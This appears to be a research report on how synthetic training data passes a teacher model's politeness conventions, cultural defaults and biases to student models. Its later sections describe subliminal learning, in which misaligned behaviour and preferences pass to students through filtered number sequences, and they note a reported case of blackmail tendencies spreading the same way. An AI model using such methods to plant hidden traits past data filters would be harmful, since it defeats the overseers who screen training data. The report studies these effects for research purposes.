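The study also suggests that teachers differ in their default manners. In a multiple-choice version with no stated goal, GPT-4o made nearly the same choices as when it was told to be informative (a correlation of 0.99). Llama 3.3's choices were closest to those it made when told to be both informative and kind (0.80). Two developers using different teachers could therefore end up with corpora that differ in tone, even if neither considered tone. However, the tests were in English and used models from 2024, and a newer teacher may behave differently.

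### Taarof in five models

Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 450 role-play scenarios set in Iran. In one, a taxi driver says at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time," and the passenger should insist on paying. Persian custom calls for taarof in about 70 percent of the scenarios. In the rest it would be out of place, such as when a cook needs an honest opinion of a dish. GPT-4 judged each answer against a written description of the expected behaviour, and agreed with human labels on 94 percent of a sample of 50.

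| Who answered | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The five models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, scored 40 to 48 points below native speakers and about the same as people with no Iranian background. All of them date from 2024, and scores for current frontier models don't seem to be available.

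The models' answers were rarely rude. A general politeness classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent met Persian expectations. A developer who screened a synthetic corpus with such a classifier would keep most of the answers that didn't meet those expectations.

Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6 to 68.6 percent and GPT-4o's by 33 points. The models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English answers showed. A developer who wants Persian training data should therefore probably prompt the teacher in Persian, because translating its English answers would carry over the English manners.

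Some correct answers came with a bad reason. When a woman offered to pay in a restaurant, GPT-4o insisted on paying, explaining that men customarily cover the meal. Taarof calls for the same insistence regardless of the diners' sex. Training on that answer would expose a student to the right behaviour along with a rule about gender that isn't part of taarof.

Taarof could be an unusually hard case, but there is weaker evidence of the same problem in Chinese. For *NORMDIAL*, Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write dialogues that follow or break social norms. For example, a Chinese speaker might respond to a superior's compliment by admitting to shortcomings, while an American might say thank you. Raters gave the Chinese dialogues 3.78 out of 5 for sounding native, compared with 4.60 for dialogues that people wrote for the same task. The English scores were closer, at 4.78 and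 4.95. However, transcripts of real Chinese conversations scored 3.81, so the raters may partly have been rewarding careful writing.

### Why manner should copy easily

SFT reinforces whatever recurs in the teacher's answers, and manner of speaking recurs more than any opinion. A view on abortion affects the loss only in the few answers that mention abortion, while a habit of thanking the user affects it in almost all of them.

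A constant habit is also easy for a student to learn. If a teacher always sounds confident, the student can match it by making confident phrasing more probable in general. Taarof is harder to learn because the right form depends on who is speaking to whom. A student will therefore probably learn how often its teacher hedges before it learns when to hedge.

Preference optimization can add to the effect. Standard preference pairs taught the student models in Bhatia and colleagues' study little about values, but the responses in these pairs differ in tone and style, which gives a student the contrast it needs to learn a manner of speaking.

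### The students of ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that student models easily copy a teacher's style. The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had shared online. In initial evaluations, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

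The researchers then compared the style of a LLaMA student with ChatGPT's on the same prompts. They used a second ChatGPT answer to each prompt as a ceiling, since ChatGPT's own style varies between answers. The last column gives the transfer fraction calculated from their figures, with the untrained LLaMA in place of a control student.

| Measure of style | Untrained | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Transfer fraction |
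|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 0.97 |
| Ends with a summary where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 0.87 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Sounds authoritative | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 1.00 |

The student had fully picked up the authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, but it needed far more data to learn which questions ChatGPT answers with a list. This fits the expectation that students learn a teacher's constant habits first.

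The 13-billion-parameter student became less accurate on facts, however. Its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31. When the researchers trained the same base model on about 6,000 similar questions and answers written by ChatGPT, it reached 27. Student models can therefore learn facts from a corpus about facts, but they pick up style whatever the subject, presumably because every conversation in the corpus displays it.

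The students also became less toxic and learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. These behaviors are closer to social norms than the use of lists is.

These fractions almost certainly overstate what came from ChatGPT in particular, because there was no true control student. Many other conversational teacher models would also have taught LLaMA to write lists and use a confident tone.

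The study's pessimism about ability is now out of date, since developers routinely teach mathematics and code with another model's worked answers, as the Olmo 3 recipe shows. Its finding about style has held up better, and the match in reasoning length in *Learning to Learn from Context* is a recent example. But a student's manner doesn't match its teacher's in every trait, as Google DeepMind's result on negative emotion shows.

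### Honorifics and register

English speakers can leave their relationship with the listener vague, but speakers of many other languages have to mark it in their grammar. Korean marks it in the verb ending, and *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles, two of which are falling out of use. Japanese has respectful forms for what other people do and humble forms for what the speaker does. In an example from *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (2023), "I had toast" changes from *tabemashita* to the humble *itadakimashita*.

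Hindi speakers must choose whether to show respect even when they talk about someone who isn't there. "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* with respect and *vaha chikitsak hai* without it. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta et al., 2025) compared Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia with text from six models. In one task, a model wrote a paragraph about a named figure in English and then translated it. GPT-4o's Hindi translations used honorifics 56.1 percent of the time. That is well below Wikipedia's rates for the two languages, 77.9 and 86.6 percent, though the paper is inconsistent about which rate belongs to Hindi.

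A likely reason is that the English paragraph contained no honorifics to translate, so the model had to guess. Hindi training data translated from an English corpus may lose honorifics in the same way, whichever model wrote the English. Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard, though, because its Hindi articles use honorifics more often for men than for women, and a student could learn that difference too.

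In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere reports that an early version of its translation model had trouble with tone and formality. The developers collected text in eight languages that mark formality, including Japanese and Korean, and had a model label each passage as formal, informal or ambivalent. They then machine-translated the passages into English and trained the student to translate the English back into the original text. The student therefore learned to write from text with authentic register, and only its input was machine-translated.

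### What students have picked up so far

The evidence is much stronger for teachers than for students. No published experiment appears to have trained students on two teachers' Korean or Hindi answers and compared the students' honorifics. Direct comparisons of inherited apologies or hedging are also hard to find.

Korean would suit such a test well. One teacher could answer every prompt in a formal style and another in an informal one, and a simple program could count the verb endings in their students' answers. *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of in-car assistants, already uses sentence endings to catch answers in the wrong style, though endings alone can't confirm that a style is right. For Hindi, *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) provides 500 prompts ranging from courteous to rude, which researchers could use to test whether a student's register changes with the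 user's.

The closest controlled evidence is Kunz (2026), *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, which tested whether models give a higher probability to natural Swedish than to Swedish that reads like translated English. For example, *Låt oss ta en titt* translates "let us take a look" word for word, but a Swede might sooner say *Kom så kollar vi* ("come, then we check"). Models acquired the preference for natural phrasing slowly during pretraining. When Kunz fine-tuned them on instructions machine-translated from English, they lost much of that preference early on, while their grammatical ability declined only slightly.

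This result is about idiom, and an unidiomatic sentence can still be polite. But it shows that a student can pick up the foreign manner of its training text while its grammar stays nearly intact, so a test of correctness alone would miss the change. Many developers of models for smaller languages rely on translated instructions because they have little else.

Training on more text in a language isn't a reliable remedy. Sakhaeirad and colleagues gave models pairs of statements about 81 Persian customs, with one statement in each pair following the custom and the other violating it. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63 percent of the correct statements and rejected 73 percent of the violations. Dorna2, a version with further training on Persian text, accepted 91 percent of the correct statements but rejected only 30 percent of the violations. It had mostly become more likely to accept statements of either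 kind. The study doesn't examine who wrote the Persian text, so it provides no evidence about inheritance from a teacher.

To teach manners to a student model, Gohari Sadr and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 532 model-written examples. They drew these from the five models' answers and from pairs of appropriate and inappropriate answers by GPT-4, which they filtered by hand. They then tested the student on 105 scenarios held back from training. Where taarof was expected, its accuracy rose from 37.2 percent to 59.0 with SFT and to 79.5 with DPO, close to the native speakers' 81.8. It also improved where taarof was out of place, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

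Twelve examples in the prompt brought the original Llama to 57.6 percent without any training, so SFT's gain is less impressive than it looks. DPO's advantage is easier to explain here than in most preference training, because the fitting and unfitting answers differed in the manner of speaking being tested.

The experiment shows that a few hundred model-written examples can teach a convention of politeness, but it is poor evidence that students inherit their teachers' manners. The five models that supplied some of the answers scored no higher than 42 percent, and the student outscored them because people had decided which answers were good. GPT-4 also wrote part of the training data and judged the results, which may have inflated the student's score.

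Some of the subtler rules didn't pass at all. In one test, the student played an employee with a seafood allergy whose boss proposed a sushi dinner. Under taarof, the employee should keep quiet about the allergy at first. After SFT, the student thanked the boss and offered to find a sushi restaurant without seafood.

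## How do cultural defaults pass to the student?

When a prompt asks for a short story about a wedding, the teacher model has to supply almost all the details, including the couple's names, the meal, the relatives who give speeches and how the evening ends. If the prompt names no culture, the model tends to use the details its training made most probable, which are usually the ones most common in the text it learned from. These details enter the synthetic corpus without being marked as the model's choices.

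### How a majority custom becomes the only one

Suppose that wedding guests buy presents from a registry in 60 percent of human texts about weddings, bring cash in an envelope in 25 percent, and bring food for the feast in 15 percent. A teacher that reproduced these proportions would have only a mild default, but the way developers sample text can make that default much stronger. A model's *temperature* setting controls how strongly it favours its most probable options. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 1, the split stays at 60/25/15. At T = 0.28, if a single word decides the custom, the split becomes 95/4/1.

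Entropy measures the variety in such a split, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The human texts have 1.35 bits of entropy, and the teacher's texts have 0.32. This is equivalent to about 2.6 equally common customs in the human texts and 1.25 in the teacher's.

A student can learn from the teacher's text that registries are normal, but not that 40 percent of human texts describe something else, because a 95/4/1 corpus looks the same whether the original split was 60/25/15 or already lopsided. It also sees few examples of the details of rarer customs, such as who receives the envelope and what guests write on it. In 1,000 answers about wedding presents, food for the feast appears about 10 times instead of 150. A set of 100 answers has a 37 percent chance of never mentioning it.

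The student's pretraining may make up for some of this, since a base model has probably been trained on human text about all three customs. Fine-tuning could then make the student less likely to mention envelopes of cash without erasing what it learned about them in pretraining.

### One plot for 236 countries

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) looked for defaults of this kind in fiction. The study used prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" to generate 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all, with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Because these prompts named a nationality, the study tested what kind of story the model defaults to for a given country, not which country it defaults to when none is named.

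The stories' details vary by country. Norwegian ones have fjords and heroines called Freya or Astrid, Palestinian and Israeli ones have olive trees, and 23 of the 50 American ones have titles that begin with "The Last Train". But most have the same plot. The protagonist lives in a small town or village, or returns to one, and finds that the community is losing its traditions or facing some threat. The protagonist then solves the problem by organising a festival or other local event. In one Ghanaian story, young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist teaches everyone the traditional dances. The Norwegian stories add a forest spirit who warns that people and nature are out of balance, but the heroine often solves that by organising the village too. Even the Israeli and Palestinian stories often feature murals, festivals and friendships between neighbours.

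Many of the local details aren't very typical of Norway either. Freya is a rare name there today, and deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. The best-known Norwegian folk tales have almost the opposite plot, in which a young man called Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never considers going back.

Rettberg and Wigers base their claim of a single plot on close reading of stories from four countries and samples from many others, not on a count of plots across the whole collection. They also ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. They had included the word "potential" to stop the model from summarising existing novels, and when they left it out, the model usually wrote in each country's own language instead of English. Another wording might also have changed the plots. They have no matched set of human stories for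 comparison, and human fiction can be formulaic too. They cite a newspaper analysis of 424 films from the American Hallmark channel, which found that the heroine returns to her home town in 40 percent of them.

A developer who checked this collection by counting names and places would miss the default, because all 236 countries are equally represented, each with its own landmarks. A student trained on the stories might still learn that stories from everywhere end with a festival. To catch this, the developer would have to compare the plots, including who leaves, who returns, what causes the trouble and how it ends. Nobody appears to have trained students on these stories and examined the plots they write, so it isn't known whether a plot passes to a student as readily as a tone of voice.

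Related errors appear in ordinary answers from more recent models. *AlignCultura* (2026) found at least one cultural error in 54.9 percent of a Qwen model's answers. The most common error, at 23.5 percent, was treating an internally diverse culture as uniform.

### What surveys show about current models

Survey questions cover more of a teacher's defaults than fiction does. In the World Values Survey (WVS), people around the world answer questions about religion, family, work, trust and politics. Its seventh wave has 259 questions, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), and 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers ask a model the same questions and measure how far its answers are from those of each country's respondents.

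Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of country and language. They treated each model's answer in English, with no country named, as its default. They then tried four other prompts, all in the local language. The first only asked the question, the second added that the user was from the country, the third told the model to answer as if it were from there, and the fourth asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

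The gap between the model's answer and the human answers can range from 0 to 1. The average gap for the default answers was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap. A negative number means the model's answers moved further from the human answers.

| Model | Local language only | User from the country | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
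| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language hardly helped, and it moved three of the four models slightly away from local opinion. With taarof, by contrast, translating the scenarios into Persian brought large gains. A developer who prompts a teacher in Hindi may therefore get better Hindi manners without more typically Indian values. Three of the models came closest to local opinion when the prompt asked for a prediction, so they had learned more about other countries than their default answers show. But developers who generate a general-purpose corpus seldom ask for predictions, so the default answers enter the data.

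The prompts helped most for Arabic-speaking countries, India and China, and least for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues think this is because the English-speaking countries needed a smaller adjustment, which implies the default answers were already closer to those countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), which covered 20 countries and an earlier set of models, the United States was by far the closest match for every model. Models released since both studies may have different defaults.

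A model that gives the majority's answer can still have a gap of 0.3 or more, because the researchers recorded one answer per model for each question and setting and compared it with the full spread of human answers. If 60 percent of a country's respondents say yes and 40 percent say no, a model that says yes has a gap of 0.4. The changes in the table are therefore more informative than the gaps themselves. Gemini gave no usable answer to between 14 and 21 percent of the questions, often because it refused, so its figures describe only the questions it answered.

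A larger weakness is that WVS questions come with fixed answers, while teachers write free text. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that compared models' questionnaire answers with how the same models completed everyday situations in their own words. The median rank correlation was 0.04, or practically none. Other research it cites found models fairly consistent across the two formats, so the size of the problem is in dispute. Wording can matter too. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) reports that LaMDA, a 2022 Google model, gave divergent answers to nearly equivalent questions about the importance of family.

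Comparisons between models seem more reliable than any one model's score. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two reasonable options and varied the role, topic, language and temperature. Scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. This is a reason to study inheritance by giving the teacher, student and control student identical questions and comparing their answers, rather than placing each model on a map of world cultures. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, add that a model whose answers match a culture's on a few issues may not match it on others. A student could also pick up its teacher's story plots while its survey answers stay the same.

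### When training shows only one side

The invented 95/4/1 corpus is close to one-sided. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested the effect of training a model on entirely one-sided data. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that represent opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one end, training a separate copy of each model for each end of six dimensions. They excluded questions about work and family from training.

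The models chose the trained side on nearly every test question well before they had seen all the training data once. This happened on work and family questions too, and even when a model had first favored the other side. Training used only multiple-choice questions, but the new default also appeared in answers the models wrote in their own words. DPO and reinforcement learning shifted defaults in the same way.

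The models also became harder to steer. At the start, they would usually take either side if the prompt told them to. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction, and in most of these cases they could no longer identify which option matched the other side. Some models could still argue for the opposing option in free text for a while after they stopped picking it.

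Much of this loss was reversible. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the final Llama models only to identify which option expressed which side. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while the trained default largely remained. The prompts for the two tasks were similar, which may account for part of the recovery. Even so, the result supports the idea that fine-tuning can hide knowledge without erasing it. In the invented case, a student might retain knowledge of envelopes of cash but mention them only when given more than an ordinary request.

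Preference optimization can turn a slight preference into a strong default. Suppose answers with a registry always score at least Δ higher than the others. In theory, training then multiplies their odds by at least e^(kΔ), where k grows as the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. If kΔ is 2.3, the odds rise tenfold, and a 60/25/15 split becomes about 94/4/2. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a penalty when the model's mix of perspectives departs from one the developer has chosen. In two preliminary tests, the penalty brought the mix on one cultural dimension closer to its target while training pushed another dimension to one side.

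The labels in these experiments were fixed options rather than a teacher's prose, and in the fine-tuning runs they were all consistent with one another. In an ordinary synthetic corpus, a wedding custom is an incidental detail in a few answers, so narrowing would probably be slower and less complete.

### Training a model on text it wrote itself

*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the effects of including generated text with gender and cultural biases in a model's training data. In the experiments, the model trains on its own output rather than a separate teacher's.

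The study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of human and generated text, with generated text making up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the data. For gender, the human text was biographies from six professions, and Llama wrote more of them. For culture, the human text was survey questions with average human answers from Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures, and Llama answered such questions in the role of someone from each culture.

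The researchers introduced bias through six kinds of prompt. These signalled a person's identity through one label, several labels or only a name, and either described the person alone or compared two people. A seventh, neutral prompt asked only for a biography of someone such as a nurse. This prompt comes closest to testing a default because it leaves the person's gender and culture open.

The fine-tuned models then did ten tasks:

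| Task | Effect of adding generated text |
|---|---|
| Identify a profession from a biography | More accurate for men, less accurate for women |
| Recommend a salary | Higher for both, but usually more so for men |
| Choose whom to hire | More candidates with Spanish names, especially men; fewer with Arabic names |
| Detect offensive language, hate speech, spam and vulgarity (four tasks) | Generally better at 10 and 20 percent |
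| Detect bias and abuse (two tasks) | Worse, and increasingly so as the share grew |
| Write stories about named characters | More negative adjectives for Arabic characters at 20 and 50 percent, fewer for Spanish ones |

The neutral prompt produced the largest disparities in hiring. With that prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for five of the six professions, including software engineer and professor. Training on this corpus made the model worse at classifying women's biographies, though a developer who counted the men and women in it might have expected the opposite.

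The direction of the effect also depended on the model. When Li and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with GPT-4o-mini, replacing half of 89,600 human biographies with generated ones, women's recommended salaries and share of hires rose and men's fell. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier fairness training caused this, but they didn't test it. Four Qwen3 models changed in the same direction as Llama, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B changed in the opposite direction. That model is an older Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's text, so either R1 or the older base could explain the reversal, and the experiment can't separate the two. Generated text may strengthen whatever tendency the model that produced it already has.

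Some of these results apply more directly to a separate teacher than others, depending on the task. In the gender experiments, the generated biography was part of the question, whereas a teacher normally writes the answers. Some of the cultural experiments are closer to ordinary distillation, because the questions stayed the same and only the answers came from Llama instead of people. In those experiments, the model trained without generated text serves as a control student that learned from human answers. The drop in bias detection is therefore evidence that the source of the answers matters, but not that one model's defaults pass to another.

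*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) examines separate teachers. On ordinary prompts, models distilled from a reasoning teacher produced stereotypes in 10.5 percent of cases, compared with 4.9 percent for instruction-tuned models. Toxicity rose much less, from 17.7 to 20.3 percent. The comparison has no control student with a different teacher, so some of the increase may come from reasoning training in general rather than the teacher's own biases.

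### Three remedies during training

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the harm without removing the generated text. One method put a warning in front of each generated example that it might contain bias. Another replaced names and cultural labels with a placeholder and made gendered words neutral. The third added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (average embedding of human examples − average embedding of generated examples)²

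An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a text inside the model. The penalty pushes the model to represent human and generated text more similarly on average.

All three methods recovered some accuracy on women's biographies, and the warning worked best overall. It could backfire when generated text made up 5 percent of the data and openly compared a man with a woman, perhaps because the warning drew more attention to the contrast. For salaries and hiring, the penalty worked best, particularly when the share of generated text was small. When that share was 50 percent, some kinds of bias still made the model worse than if it had trained on no generated text. Masking was the weakest method on the gender tasks because a biography can convey a stereotype without any of the masked words.

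None of the methods worked reliably on the cultural tasks. In the classification tests, they did poorly when the questions were the same and only the answers differed, which is the condition most like ordinary distillation. Li and colleagues conclude that changing fine-tuning isn't enough to address the subtler biases, and that developers also need to take care when generating the training text.

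### Could both models have learned the default from the web?

A student may have learned to assume there is a gift registry from web pages rather than from its teacher. This is plausible because unrelated models show similarities. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested a diverse group of models and found similar value patterns in all but a few.

A control student addresses this objection, and *Imprinting* (2026) uses a suitable design, although it concerns harmful requests instead of culture. The researchers had three versions of a teacher answer the same science and mathematics questions. One was unmodified, one tended to accept harmful requests, and one tended to avoid them. The researchers kept only those of the 16,364 questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained a student on each version's correct answers. This filtering also rules out the teachers' mistakes as an explanation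 for any difference between the students. Using the same design with teachers that differ in their cultural defaults would directly test for cultural inheritance.

The experiment by Dierking and colleagues answers the objection in a similar way. Fine-tuning moved copies of the same model to opposite ends of a cultural dimension, so pretraining can't account for the difference. The result shows that fine-tuning can override a default learned from the web, but not that a teacher's prose would have the same effect.

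Comparing students of different teachers can greatly underestimate transfer when the teachers share a default. Suppose one teacher mentions a registry in 95 percent of its answers and its student does so in 90 percent, while a second teacher and its student do so in 94 and 89 percent. With the second student as the control, the first has a transfer fraction of (90 − 89)/(95 − 89), or about 0.17, which rests on a difference too small to trust. Suppose also that a third student, trained on human answers to the same prompts, mentions a registry in 60 percent of its answers. With that student as the control, the fraction is (90 − 60)/(95 − 60), or about 0.86.

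The first figure concerns the choice of teacher, which is how this report defines inheritance, and the second concerns the choice to use a model's text at all. A study of cultural defaults needs to control for both, because replacing one teacher with another would do little to restore customs that both teachers leave out.

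## Why can a norm pass through text that never states it?

Conmy's Llama student learned to deny events in Chinese history from Qwen's answers, although he had removed every answer flagged as China-sensitive. Google DeepMind researchers met the same puzzle with date confusion and blackmail, and drew up a list of possible explanations. Four of them matter most for social norms:

- *Mild traces*: the text contains faint instances of the norm that no filter flags.
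- *Subliminal learning*: the text carries the norm in patterns whose content is unrelated to it.
- *Persona inference*: the student infers what kind of assistant would write such text, and adopts the rest of that character.
- *Underspecification*: the text leaves the norm open, and the student falls back on its pretraining.

More than one can operate at once, but they make different predictions about which students will acquire a norm.

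### Mild traces

Suppose a user asks about a neighbour's loud music, and the teacher suggests telling the building manager. No judge model would flag this as a view about confrontation. But if the teacher steers people slightly away from confrontation in thousands of answers about landlords, colleagues and in-laws, a student could learn to do so on any topic.

A filter that judges one answer at a time could miss a norm because each answer contains almost no trace of it, while training adds up the effects of all the answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each answer shifts the student towards avoiding confrontation by 0.01 units on average, with a random scatter of 1 unit. Over n answers, the shifts add up to 0.01n, while the scatter grows only with √n. After 100 answers, the total shift is 1 unit and the scatter is 10. After a million, the total shift is 10,000 units and the scatter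 is 1,000.

If this is what happens, the norm should grow stronger gradually as the amount of the teacher's text increases. It should also pass between unrelated models, because advice to see the building manager means much the same to any model trained on human writing. The explanation's weakness is that it's hard to refute, because whenever a norm survives a filter, someone can propose even fainter traces.

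Supposedly clean data often keeps words associated with the trait, which is an objection to more exotic explanations of how the trait passes. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) point out in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that two earlier reports of traits crossing between model families used filtered natural-language text, which can carry much richer meaning than numbers. Conmy's censorship result is open to the same objection.

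Words associated with a preference can contribute substantially to its transfer. Tang and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for bears and trained a student to match its next-word probabilities on text that didn't mention bears. Bear-related words appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next words more than a hundred times as often as they did among the original model's. When the researchers left 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss, transfer fell sharply but not to zero, and they couldn't rule out that other related words accounted for the rest. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities, whereas a student trained only on text would see such words only when the teacher wrote them.

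### Numbers that pass on a preference for cats

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, removed nearly all the meaning from the training text. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Give a model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
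2. Delete any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the resulting student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Shuffling the numbers across answers greatly weakened it in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that the order of the numbers matters.

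In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues repeated the procedure with two open models. They also used a misaligned teacher and counted its student's misaligned answers.

| Trait | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Prefers whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Prefers cats | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
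| Gives misaligned answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Results varied greatly between repeated runs, with a standard deviation for owls of 15.7 points in Qwen and 22.5 in Llama. A favourite animal isn't a social norm, but misaligned answers come closer to one, and in Qwen they passed to students through numbers alone. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that even a meaningless habit, favouring one answer letter in multiple-choice questions, passed to students in seven of eight models, with shifts ranging from under 0.2 points to about 10.

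### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, where the mathematics is easier to follow. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and a few extra outputs that stand for nothing. Training the teacher only on the digit outputs also changes its extra outputs, because both sets depend on the same internal layers (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026). The student starts with the teacher's initial parameters and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. On average, the students recognised 55 percent of real digits, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

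Let θ₀ be the list of parameter values both models start with. Training changes the teacher's values to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ lists the change in each parameter. The Jacobian, J, is a table with one row for each output the student will be trained to match and one column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that parameter changes, measured at θ₀. If Δ is small, the teacher's training has changed these outputs by about JΔ.

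The student therefore starts with outputs that differ from the teacher's by JΔ. Suppose its loss is half the squared difference. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then moves its parameters by

δ = η JᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. J converts the teacher's movement into a change in outputs, and Jᵀ converts that change back into a movement of parameters. The inner product of the two movements, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, is

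Δ · δ = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

The term ‖JΔ‖² is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's training left all these outputs unchanged. The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's movement, whatever the inputs are. If Δ was one small step of gradient descent on some task, such as recognising digits, then to a first approximation the student can't get worse at that task and will usually improve.

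The student may copy the teacher's change only partially, as a case with one output and two parameters shows. If J = (1, 2), Δ = (3, −1) and η = 1, then JΔ = 1 and the student moves by (1, 2). The inner product of the student's and teacher's moves is 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive even though their second parameters moved in opposite directions.

The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters because it uses the same Jacobian, J, for both. A student that starts elsewhere has its own Jacobian, K, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's original outputs by b. Its first step is ηKᵀ(JΔ + b), and the inner product of that step with Δ is η(KΔ) · (JΔ + b), which can be negative. In the example, it is −1 when K = (1, 4) and b = 0. In the terms of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the two models do not share the structures that link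 a bias to a pattern in the output.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Zhang and Chen (2026) stress in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the result covers only the first small step. Later steps start from different parameters, where J has changed. Kitkana and Arora found that, over a whole training run, the student's updates stayed almost at right angles to the direction that would improve digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, but the overlap was positive in 78 percent of steps. When they removed the overlapping part from each update, digit recognition fell to 10 percent, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. In this setting, a tiny but persistent alignment caused the transfer.

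A shared start doesn't guarantee that a trait will pass. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, then trained each teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students with the same start were trained to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. The confusion hardly passed between convolutional networks, a standard design for images, but a small, simpler network acquired about 41 percent of its teacher's error rate. The teacher's change has to affect the outputs that the student trains on. By the same logic, a new way of declining invitations could pass through a teacher's algebra only if learning it also changed the algebra that the teacher writes.

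Transfer is harder to explain in language models because a text contains only one chosen token at each position, not the teacher's full set of probabilities. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) argue that transfer is unsurprising when the student has the probabilities but puzzling when it has only the text. They trace the signal to a small number of *divergence tokens*, positions where teachers with different biases would choose different tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, excluding those positions from training eliminated the transfer.

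### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W₀, the new weights are

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the change. The number r is the *rank*. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, an add-on of rank 8 has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

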